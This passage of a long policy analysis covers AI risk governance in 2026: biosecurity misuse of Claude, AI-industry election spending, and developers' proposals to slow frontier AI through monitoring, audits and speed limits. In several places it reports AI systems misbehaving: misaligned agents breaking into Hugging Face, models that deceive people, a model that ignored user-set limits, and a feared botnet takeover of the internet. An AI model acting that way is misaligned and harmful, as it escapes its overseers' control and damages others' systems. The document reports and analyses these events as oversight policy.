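Malicious actors could also delay safeguards, a kind of sabotage that Kallenborn and Ackerman call an "existential spoiler". For example, an employee who wanted people to lose control of AI could remove the safeguards from a very capable system built by others. This would still require technical knowledge and access, but much less money than building the system.

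A terrorist attack could speed up AI even if the terrorists didn't intend it to. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a government that responds to an attack by sending a superintelligent AI after the culprits and hastily removing limits on what it can do. Nothing like this has happened, but governments have often accepted new dangers in their hurry to respond to an attack.

### Malevolent people in power

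Rulers can harm people with AI and speed up its development. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that we should worry about people in powerful positions who are unusually manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. People with these traits may be especially keen to gain power, and Hitler and Stalin showed how much harm such people can do when they control a state.

Neither Hitler nor Stalin would have had much reason to press Torres's button, because dictators need people to rule. But a ruler like them could order a frontier model built for surveillance or war, pay for the chips, and imprison anyone who said it wasn't safe. AI might also reduce their dependence on soldiers and officials, who have sometimes refused orders or removed a leader. Such a ruler would want to keep control of the AI, which gives them some reason to be careful. However, they might be overconfident,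 or their staff might be afraid to tell them about a problem.

Althaus and Baumann suggest finding ways to detect these traits and keep people who have them out of power. High-security biological laboratories already screen staff who handle dangerous material. Screening politicians or company founders would be much harder, because they can learn which answers a psychologist wants and may have influence over whoever runs the test. Their opponents might also misuse a diagnosis against them. A safer approach is to limit what any one person can order an AI to do, since this would help even if nobody had correctly judged that person's character.

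### The dispute over Anthropic's misuse report

The best-known recent cases of possible bioweapons research using AI involve professional scientists, not cults. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work on viruses or toxins. The company banned the accounts, but it couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate, according to Volz's *New York Times* article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Research that helps scientists make a vaccine can also help them make a disease more dangerous. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way".

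In one case, Anthropic could tell that the researchers meant to do the work at a military institute. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before its release, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, was more cautious. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* quotes him as saying that nobody could determine what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, Koblentz would want to know about the scientists' publications, institutions and funding.

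The biologist Kristian Andersen told the journal *Science* that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic research. According to the Greek news site Dnews, he said researchers often study mutations that already exist in nature to learn how a virus causes disease or how to treat it. He also worried that a company could decide by itself which research was too dangerous and shut it down.

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed risky experiments on viruses, replied that the users had hidden their identities and tried to get around Anthropic's safeguards. He didn't think conscientious scientists would behave like this.

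How strong his reply is depends on what the users were hiding. Anthropic doesn't allow people in some countries to use Claude, so a scientist there has to disguise their location to use it even for harmless work. Suppose one in 100 such scientists is hostile, and all the hostile ones disguise their location but only half of the others do. Then only about 2% of those who disguise their location are hostile. Anthropic says the users in this case also disguised the purpose of their research, which is more suspicious. But a scientist who thought the filters were blocking legitimate work might do this too.

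Marc Eloit, a retired virologist whom Wain-Hobson quotes, thought the researchers could have achieved everything in the cases without AI. But he also thought AI would make such methods accessible to more people and might discover new ways to make diseases worse. His view matches the risk-chain model, in which making steps easier makes little difference to experts but a large difference to everyone else.

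The users in these cases had Anthropic's less powerful models. The company is confident that its models from early and mid-2025 couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but WDBO reports that the company no longer considers the evidence certain for its current models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said none of this was evidence of an imminent attack, but that he was still very worried about AI that can speed up advanced biology.

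Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account, because it didn't name the researchers, their institutions or their countries. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company keeps making claims nobody can verify. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to make its models sound powerful. But publishing names could ruin the career of an innocent scientist. Weber and the microbiologist Susan Monarez both reviewed the report before publication, and both took the danger seriously.

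Anthropic acted reasonably in blocking the accounts, even if most of the researchers were innocent, because delaying an experiment usually does little harm compared with a deliberate epidemic. But no law required the company to block them, as Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report*. Representative Greg Casar likewise told Common Dreams that the public is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". A company with a laxer policy could have let all five projects continue, and nobody can ban users from an open model running on their own computers.

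## The political fight over limits

Legislators could require precautions like Anthropic's account bans and regulate how developers test and release their models. Groups funded largely by AI executives and investors spent roughly $100 million on the 2026 American elections, some to prevent strict rules and others to pass them.

### How lobbying speeds up AI

Suppose a state is about to require two months of outside testing before each release of a frontier model, and lobbyists persuade it to delay the requirement by two years. Every model released in those two years reaches the public two months sooner, without the tests. If the tests were the safeguard that would have made a dangerous capability manageable, the capability arrives two months earlier and the safeguard 24 months later, so the world is exposed for 26 months longer.

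It matters which rules a group opposes, because a badly designed rule can do harm, for example by keeping safety staff busy with forms. Lobbyists who get rid of such a rule may leave everyone safer.

Lobbyists can also stop a rule before anyone proposes it. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, thinks these groups mainly want to send a message to other candidates. She says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that whichever side wins will use its victories "as sort of a threat". If a group spends $8 million to defeat one legislator and 20 others drop their AI bills, it has paid $400,000 a bill. We know little about how often this works, because nobody can count the bills that legislators never wrote. It didn't work on Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*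 (2026) reports that the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and that he campaigned against AI money and won his race for the state senate.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised. In its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the group said it would oppose efforts that reduced AI's benefits by "unduly constraining or delaying AI development". Its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, but not OpenAI itself.

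The network consists of super PACs and nonprofits that campaign on issues. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. One of the network's super PACs, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans.

The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* that Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of cryptocurrency, in 2024. Congress later passed a major bill that the industry wanted. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, so the new group's donors had some reason to expect results.

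Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It supports candidates who want stronger safeguards and has a super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift can be used to influence an election. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

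The restriction on Anthropic's gifts probably matters less than it seems to. If Anthropic pays for public education, Public First can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

### One national rule or fifty

The two networks disagree most about whether a national AI law should override state laws. Leading the Future wants one national framework. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI supported a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill. The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

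Its supporters also argue that having many sets of rules favours large firms, because a small company needs almost as many lawyers as a big one to comply. If following each state's rules cost $200,000 a year, complying in all fifty states would cost $10 million, half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million a year. The same bill would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

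This is a good argument against rules that apply to every company using AI, but a much weaker one against laws about catastrophic risk, because these usually exempt small companies. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety protocols, applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to 404 Media. In the example above, even the smallest of these developers would pay at most 2% of its revenue. States can also copy each other's laws, which makes it cheaper to comply with all of them.

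People who want to keep state laws mostly doubt that Congress would replace them with anything as strong. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says there is "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Both networks qualify their positions. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Carson says that overriding state laws would be natural if Washington had its own comprehensive approach. Vlasto denies that his group opposes state laws, citing its support for New York's RAISE Act. The main disagreement is therefore about how strict the national law should be and whether states may act while Congress decides.

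New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then got legislators to agree to a weaker version, closer to California's law. It has no such ban, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

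Leading the Future supports this version of the bill. But it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored the bill, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

### The 2026 midterms

Reports give very different totals for what the networks spent, because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | Both networks, in primaries only | $50.7 million |
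| Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate races | $79 million |
| NDTV Profit | At least $54 million by Leading the Future and more than $63 million by Public First | More than $117 million |

The first figure comes from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and the second from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The third is the sum of two figures in NDTV Profit. Public First supplied its own figure, which may be higher because it includes spending that didn't support or oppose a particular candidate for Congress. By July, the two networks had said they had raised more than $200 million, and none of these totals is close to that.

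The most expensive race was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Bores was a candidate. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result may not change how the district's representative votes on AI.

It also hurt Leading the Future. Public First's nonprofit arm said at the end of June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers attributed this to a backlash against this kind of spending (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Brockman had already given Leading the Future $25 million, but he backed out of giving another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. In October Conway said he would not donate again.

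Leading the Future's biggest gamble in the general election was Senator Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future, a closely linked super PAC, spent $4.8 million to support her. NDTV Profit puts the network's spending at $4.1 million, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports more than $2 million in spending by American Mission alone. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

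### Why win rates mislead

NDTV Profit counted 41 wins (85%) among the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided, and ten wins (59%) among the 17 that Public First backed. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without its help.

A political group can have an impressive record without changing any results. Suppose, using invented odds, that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money makes no difference, it should expect about 43 winners (38.8 + 4). Leading the Future had 41 winners, and to know whether its money mattered, we would need to know how many of those would have won anyway.

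The most visible losses are misleading too. Democrats did very well nationwide in November, and most of the Republicans that either network backed in close races were defeated. Graham might have lost by just as much if AI groups had spent nothing.

In April, Fox News reported that Leading the Future would spend $1.5 million on primaries in three reliably Republican districts, where the primary winner could expect to go to Congress. One of the three candidates it backed, Aaron Flint of Montana, won his primary but lost in November.

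A group can also help elect a candidate without getting the policies it wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor-elect, who then backed state AI regulation that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

Money may buy access to legislators, and a group that wants to block a law needs fewer of them than one that wants to pass it. Suppose a bill has an independent 60% chance of getting past each of the House, the Senate and the president. Its chance of becoming law is 0.6³ ≈ 22%. An opponent who cuts its chance in the Senate to 30% halves the total to about 11%, while a supporter who makes Senate passage certain raises it to only 36%. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop them.

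The difficulty of passing laws in Congress helps Leading the Future when it opposes a strict national law. But it also makes it hard to pass a weak national law that overrides the states, which Republicans have tried and failed to do several times. State laws remain in force while Congress does not act.

### Tobacco and oil

Critics often compare the AI industry to tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, and the comparison is partly fair. Tobacco companies also preferred one weak rule to many strong ones. In 1965 Congress required a mild health warning on cigarette packets and barred states from requiring a different one. The companies later persuaded many state legislatures to stop cities from passing stricter smoking rules.

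They often worked through groups whose names didn't mention cigarettes, and Leading the Future can be hard to recognise too. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune (2026)). In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained that American Mission and Think Big had put more than 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies, hiding who was being paid (Birnbaum (2026)). Leading the Future says its tactics are legal. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the Federal Election Commission didn't have enough members to act on the complaint.

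But AI companies differ from tobacco and oil companies in what they have told the public. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades disputing evidence that smoking kills. *Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) found that Exxon's scientists had predicted global warming accurately while the company publicly emphasised uncertainty. Anthropic, by contrast, warned of human extinction in the document it used to sell its shares. Leading the Future argues mostly about growth and China rather than whether the danger is real.

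The evidence on AI risk also differs from the evidence on smoking. By the 1960s researchers could count the smokers who had died, but nobody can count deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A person can therefore oppose AI regulation without ignoring any measured deaths, and regulators have to decide without the kind of proof they had about cigarettes.

The split within the industry has a precedent. Philip Morris supported federal regulation of tobacco in 2009, and its rivals complained that the law would protect its lead. Critics make much the same complaint about Anthropic, though the company maintains that its concern about safety is sincere.

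### Pressure from outside the industry

State laws on frontier AI mainly regulate what developers disclose. California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. From January 2027, New York will also require them to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. Illinois has passed a disclosure law too. The effect of these laws is hard to measure because most leading developers had already published policies voluntarily.

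In February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The law didn't prevent this because it lets a developer weaken its policy as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic has said that "transparency alone is insufficient" (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026)).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can demand documents from AI developers and sue those that deceive customers, for example by exaggerating their safeguards. In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But its power to punish deception doesn't cover a company that tells the truth about a dangerous model, and it has no general power to decide which models a company may train.

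Some groups publish scorecards to embarrass companies into improving. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades developers. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

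OpenAI's grade rose slightly from the C it had received that July. The index might have caused this, but OpenAI had other reasons to improve, and the graders may have had better information the second time. Companies can also raise their grades by publishing more documents, which is much easier than learning how to control a superintelligent system.

Protest groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI want companies and governments to stop the AI race. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, but neither company did what they asked. OpenAI did pause some of its training in 2026, but that was after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Protests may work more slowly, by changing what voters think. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll in November said AI would do society more harm than good, but nobody knows how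 much the protesters contributed to this.

OpenAI's employees had a more visible effect when Brockman backed out of his second donation. But the money was his own, and his decision didn't change how the company built or tested its models.

Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. These votes may affect the pace of AI more directly. Many of the voters were probably more worried about electricity bills, water and noise than about losing control of AI, but whatever their reasons, a rejection can hold back a developer that is already short of computing power. The developer can often build somewhere else, so the votes will slow AI noticeably only if most of the good sites are in places that also reject data centres.

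## The leading companies' calls to be slowed

In 2026, some of the most influential calls to slow AI down came from the people building it. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro proposed a way for developers and governments to jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development (Quartz, 2026). By the end of November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both asked for limits that would apply to their own companies, though both companies kept releasing new models.

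### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic, and most of the rest worked at OpenAI or Google.

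The letter asks for less than its title suggests. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. These might include ways to check whether a rival has stopped training. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes them as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary. Someone who wanted AI development to continue at full speed for another five years could therefore sign the letter. This may help explain why so many people did, and why OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

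Some staff went further. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the resignation helped bring worries about AI safety into the mainstream. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity vested, so he seems to have given up money by leaving. Clark, who stayed, had written in 2025 that Anthropic was growing powerful systems that "we do not fully understand". The two seem to have shared much of the same fear but disagreed about whether it was a reason to leave.

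### Amodei's first essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

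His essay, published on 12 September, proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company is keeping its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Some banks already have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
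3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei saw little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because he thought the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He wants to slow down now because today's models can deceive people and attack computers, and he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

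This resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly until a dangerous system is nearly ready and then pause. The argument is reasonable for research that needs powerful models, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because it implies the company was right to hurry until now. It doesn't apply to safeguards such as laws and protective equipment, which people could have prepared with the extra time in 2023.

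Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model from the public can prevent misuse, but the company can still use it to build a better one.

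Governments were less receptive. Romero reports that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep America dominant.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers:

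- Each company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it creates no legal duties. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they did not agree on a common auditor or a single way to test models.

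If each company chooses and pays its own evaluator, evaluators have a reason to be lenient. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and having a system assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one.

The accord is closest to the first step of Amodei's September plan. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could comply with all of them while speeding up.

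Even the first step has proved difficult. Mowshowitz writes that companies promised outside evaluators full, employee-like access but have given them less than that, partly to protect intellectual property. The worry is understandable, but the information most valuable to a competitor may also be what an evaluator most needs to see.

### Two proposals on one day

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law with five elements:

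- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including models they use only internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
- Developers could not train or release models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved enough.

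The speed limit is the most unusual element. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from running away.

How much this slows research depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose researchers work at speed 1 with the old model and speed 1 + g with the new one. If they wait w days for the new model, they lose w × g days of work at the old speed. If the new model makes research 10% faster (g = 0.1), they lose nine days of work in a 90-day wait. If it doubles the speed (g = 1), they lose 90 days. The rule would therefore slow research only slightly in ordinary times and much more as AI took over the research, which is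 what Amodei wants.

It would also limit how many times a year the cycle could repeat. Even if training took no time, a developer that had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next could complete only about four rounds a year. With Anthropic's own 14-day wait, it could complete about 26.

OpenAI published its proposal later the same day. It suggested that society should limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The company thinks that people might lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. It said it would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, according to News' *OpenAI proposes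 limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The two proposals would not always restrict the same things. An aligned AI vastly more intelligent than people would exceed OpenAI's limit even if people built it slowly enough to meet Amodei's speed limit. A modest AI that built its own successor without human help would break Amodei's rule but might fall well below OpenAI's limit.

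OpenAI wants to define its thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. More generally, for a text of N pieces with predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ (where n = N),

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/N)

Lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity is useful because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, but it is hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single piece, so its perplexity is 4. The other splits it into two pieces with a probability of 1/2 each, so its perplexity is 2, even though both models predicted the word equally well.

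Companies could correct for this by using the same units and the same secret test text. A harder problem is that perplexity can miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges. A company could use such a technique to make a model much more capable without crossing the threshold, so OpenAI would use other tests as well. Outsiders also can't check the perplexity figures OpenAI has published.

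OpenAI's proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. It also allows the limits to rise as confidence in safety improves. That makes sense if someone independent judges when to raise them, but if the companies decide, they could raise a limit whenever it became inconvenient.

### What the companies held back

Anthropic and OpenAI both made real changes in 2026, but they also kept releasing products.

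| Company | What it held back | What it still released |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos, from February to June; the start of training for its next model, from November to January; general release of new frontier models, as announced on 30 November | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
| OpenAI | Some training in July and August; training and testing of its most capable models in September; GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in late September | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

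Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said in July that the attack on Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company later said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly, in which case the pause worked as intended, but outsiders would need to see the tests to know.

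Anthropic is using its six-week delay to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

However, the delay doesn't stop all progress. *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, in the Russian magazine Профиль, cites a footnote in which Amodei says smaller-scale work will recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. The 14-day wait has an exception for safety research, which is sensible because researchers need new models to study. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety. A project that makes models more reliable,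 for example, could count as safety research and also make them more capable.

Anthropic's delay also gives the world much less than six extra weeks if its rivals don't slow down. If OpenAI stays as close behind as it was in November, it would reach the next level of capability only about eight days after Anthropic would have. The delay could still make Anthropic's own model safer, and might encourage OpenAI to wait.

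Google showed little sign of joining in. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

### Four explanations

The leading companies may be asking for limits on their own work because they are sincerely alarmed but feel unable to slow down much while their rivals continue. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Amodei and Altman explain their own position roughly this way. OpenAI argues that shared standards would let developers be careful without putting themselves at a disadvantage. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Clark and Amodei's concern is sincere.

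David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, explained such calls differently in October 2025, accusing Clark of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to serve their own interests. Strict rules can hurt small competitors most. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, similarly objected to Amodei's second essay, arguing that the leading developers would write the rules and use them to keep others out.

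The writer Cory Doctorow has suggested that the companies want a truce. Competition forces each to spend enormous sums on its next model, and a joint slowdown could let them all spend less without any falling behind.

The last explanation is publicity. When a company warns that its product may be dangerously powerful, it also tells customers and investors that the product is powerful. Amodei published his first essay after Anthropic had confidentially started the process of selling shares, and his second less than two weeks after the shares began trading.

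These motives can coexist. An executive may fear AI, think regulation would also help the company, and enjoy the good publicity. A company can also be sincere and still be doing the wrong thing. The commentator Liron Shapira believes that Anthropic's employees are worried, but thinks the company's work makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

### What a costly signal can tell us

Anyone can say they are worried, so economists look for costly signals, which are actions that would not be worth taking for someone who was pretending. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, a degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the applicant learned nothing useful, as long as less able people find it too hard to get one.

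Suppose a delay costs a company c in lost profit and earns it B in goodwill. A sincere company also values the extra safety at v. It will delay if B + v is more than c, while a company that wants only publicity will delay if B alone is more than c. The delay separates the two only if

B < c < B + v

In the earlier invented example, a six-week delay cost Anthropic $0.6 billion. If the goodwill were worth $1 billion, a company that cared nothing about safety would delay too, so we could learn nothing about its motives from the delay. But if a six-month delay cost $5 billion, the goodwill was still worth $1 billion and a sincere company valued the extra safety at $4.5 billion, only the sincere company would delay.

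Nobody knows these numbers for Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise may have had little to do with the delay, so it is only weak evidence that investors expected the delay to cost little. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining several stock indexes. The price had also already recovered from $73.85 on 25 November to about $92 before the essay appeared.

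Outsiders also have to be able to see a signal. As Tech Trenches argues, they never saw Anthropic's original training date and can't see when training begins, so they have to trust the company about both. But Anthropic had already told investors in its S-1 that it had delayed a new model for more than a month. A false statement in that filing could have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real. Embedded evaluators could also confirm it.

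Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for about four months looks like a stronger signal. Amodei said the company probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. But Anthropic was also short of chips in 2026, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone anyway. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is similarly ambiguous. The model didn't reliably stay within the limits its users set, which is dangerous but also makes it a bad product, so a company that cared only about money might have held it back too.

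Each explanation also makes predictions that the others don't.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Companies accept large costs even when they would get little credit or commercial benefit | Some costly delays, but all of them may have had other benefits |
| Rules that burden smaller firms | Companies oppose exemptions for small firms | Anthropic has supported such exemptions |
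| A truce | Companies refuse to slow down alone, and cut spending if they slow down together | Both slowed down alone; they have no joint slowdown, so nobody can check the second part |
| Publicity | Companies drop a precaution once it costs more than the attention is worth | Nobody has checked this properly, because the costs and benefits are unknown |

The evidence is probably clearest on regulatory capture, where Anthropic's proposals mostly contradict the simple version of Sacks's charge. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. He also opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws, and he doesn't want compliance with a new law to protect developers from lawsuits. A company seeking easy rules for itself would normally want both the ban and the protection from lawsuits.

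But Anthropic could gain even from rules that exempt small firms. The Decoder reports that the company wants the thresholds to shift over time from computing power to capability, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. This is a good safety reason, but the change would also extend the rules to smaller companies as they caught up. Anthropic also wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which would make it harder for cheaper competitors to copy its models. OpenAI, by contrast, supported the 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

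The truce explanation doesn't fit well with what the companies have done so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed work without a promise that the other would do the same. It fits better with what they might want next. The use of outside evaluators doesn't show whether the explanation is right, because rivals who had secretly agreed to slow down for profit would also want someone to check for cheating.

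A desire for publicity might explain the timing of an essay, but it doesn't explain well why Coxon resigned or why employees signed the July letter anonymously. Coxon and those employees could still be mistaken about the danger, and even if they are sincere, the companies may not be. The best test of a company's sincerity would be a precaution that clearly cost it a lot of money, did little for its reputation and didn't also fix a faulty product. None of the delays in 2026 clearly meets all three conditions.

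### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

American antitrust law could make it hard for developers to slow down together, even if they all wanted to. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. An antitrust suit in September 2026 drew more attention to the problem.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious when competitors agree to produce less, because this usually harms customers. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other not to release a better model for six months, a customer could argue that they had agreed to produce less.

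A safety motive might not be enough to justify an agreement among competitors. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that they couldn't justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers could argue that they were restricting a particular hazard rather than competition in general, but their lawyers couldn't be confident a court would agree.

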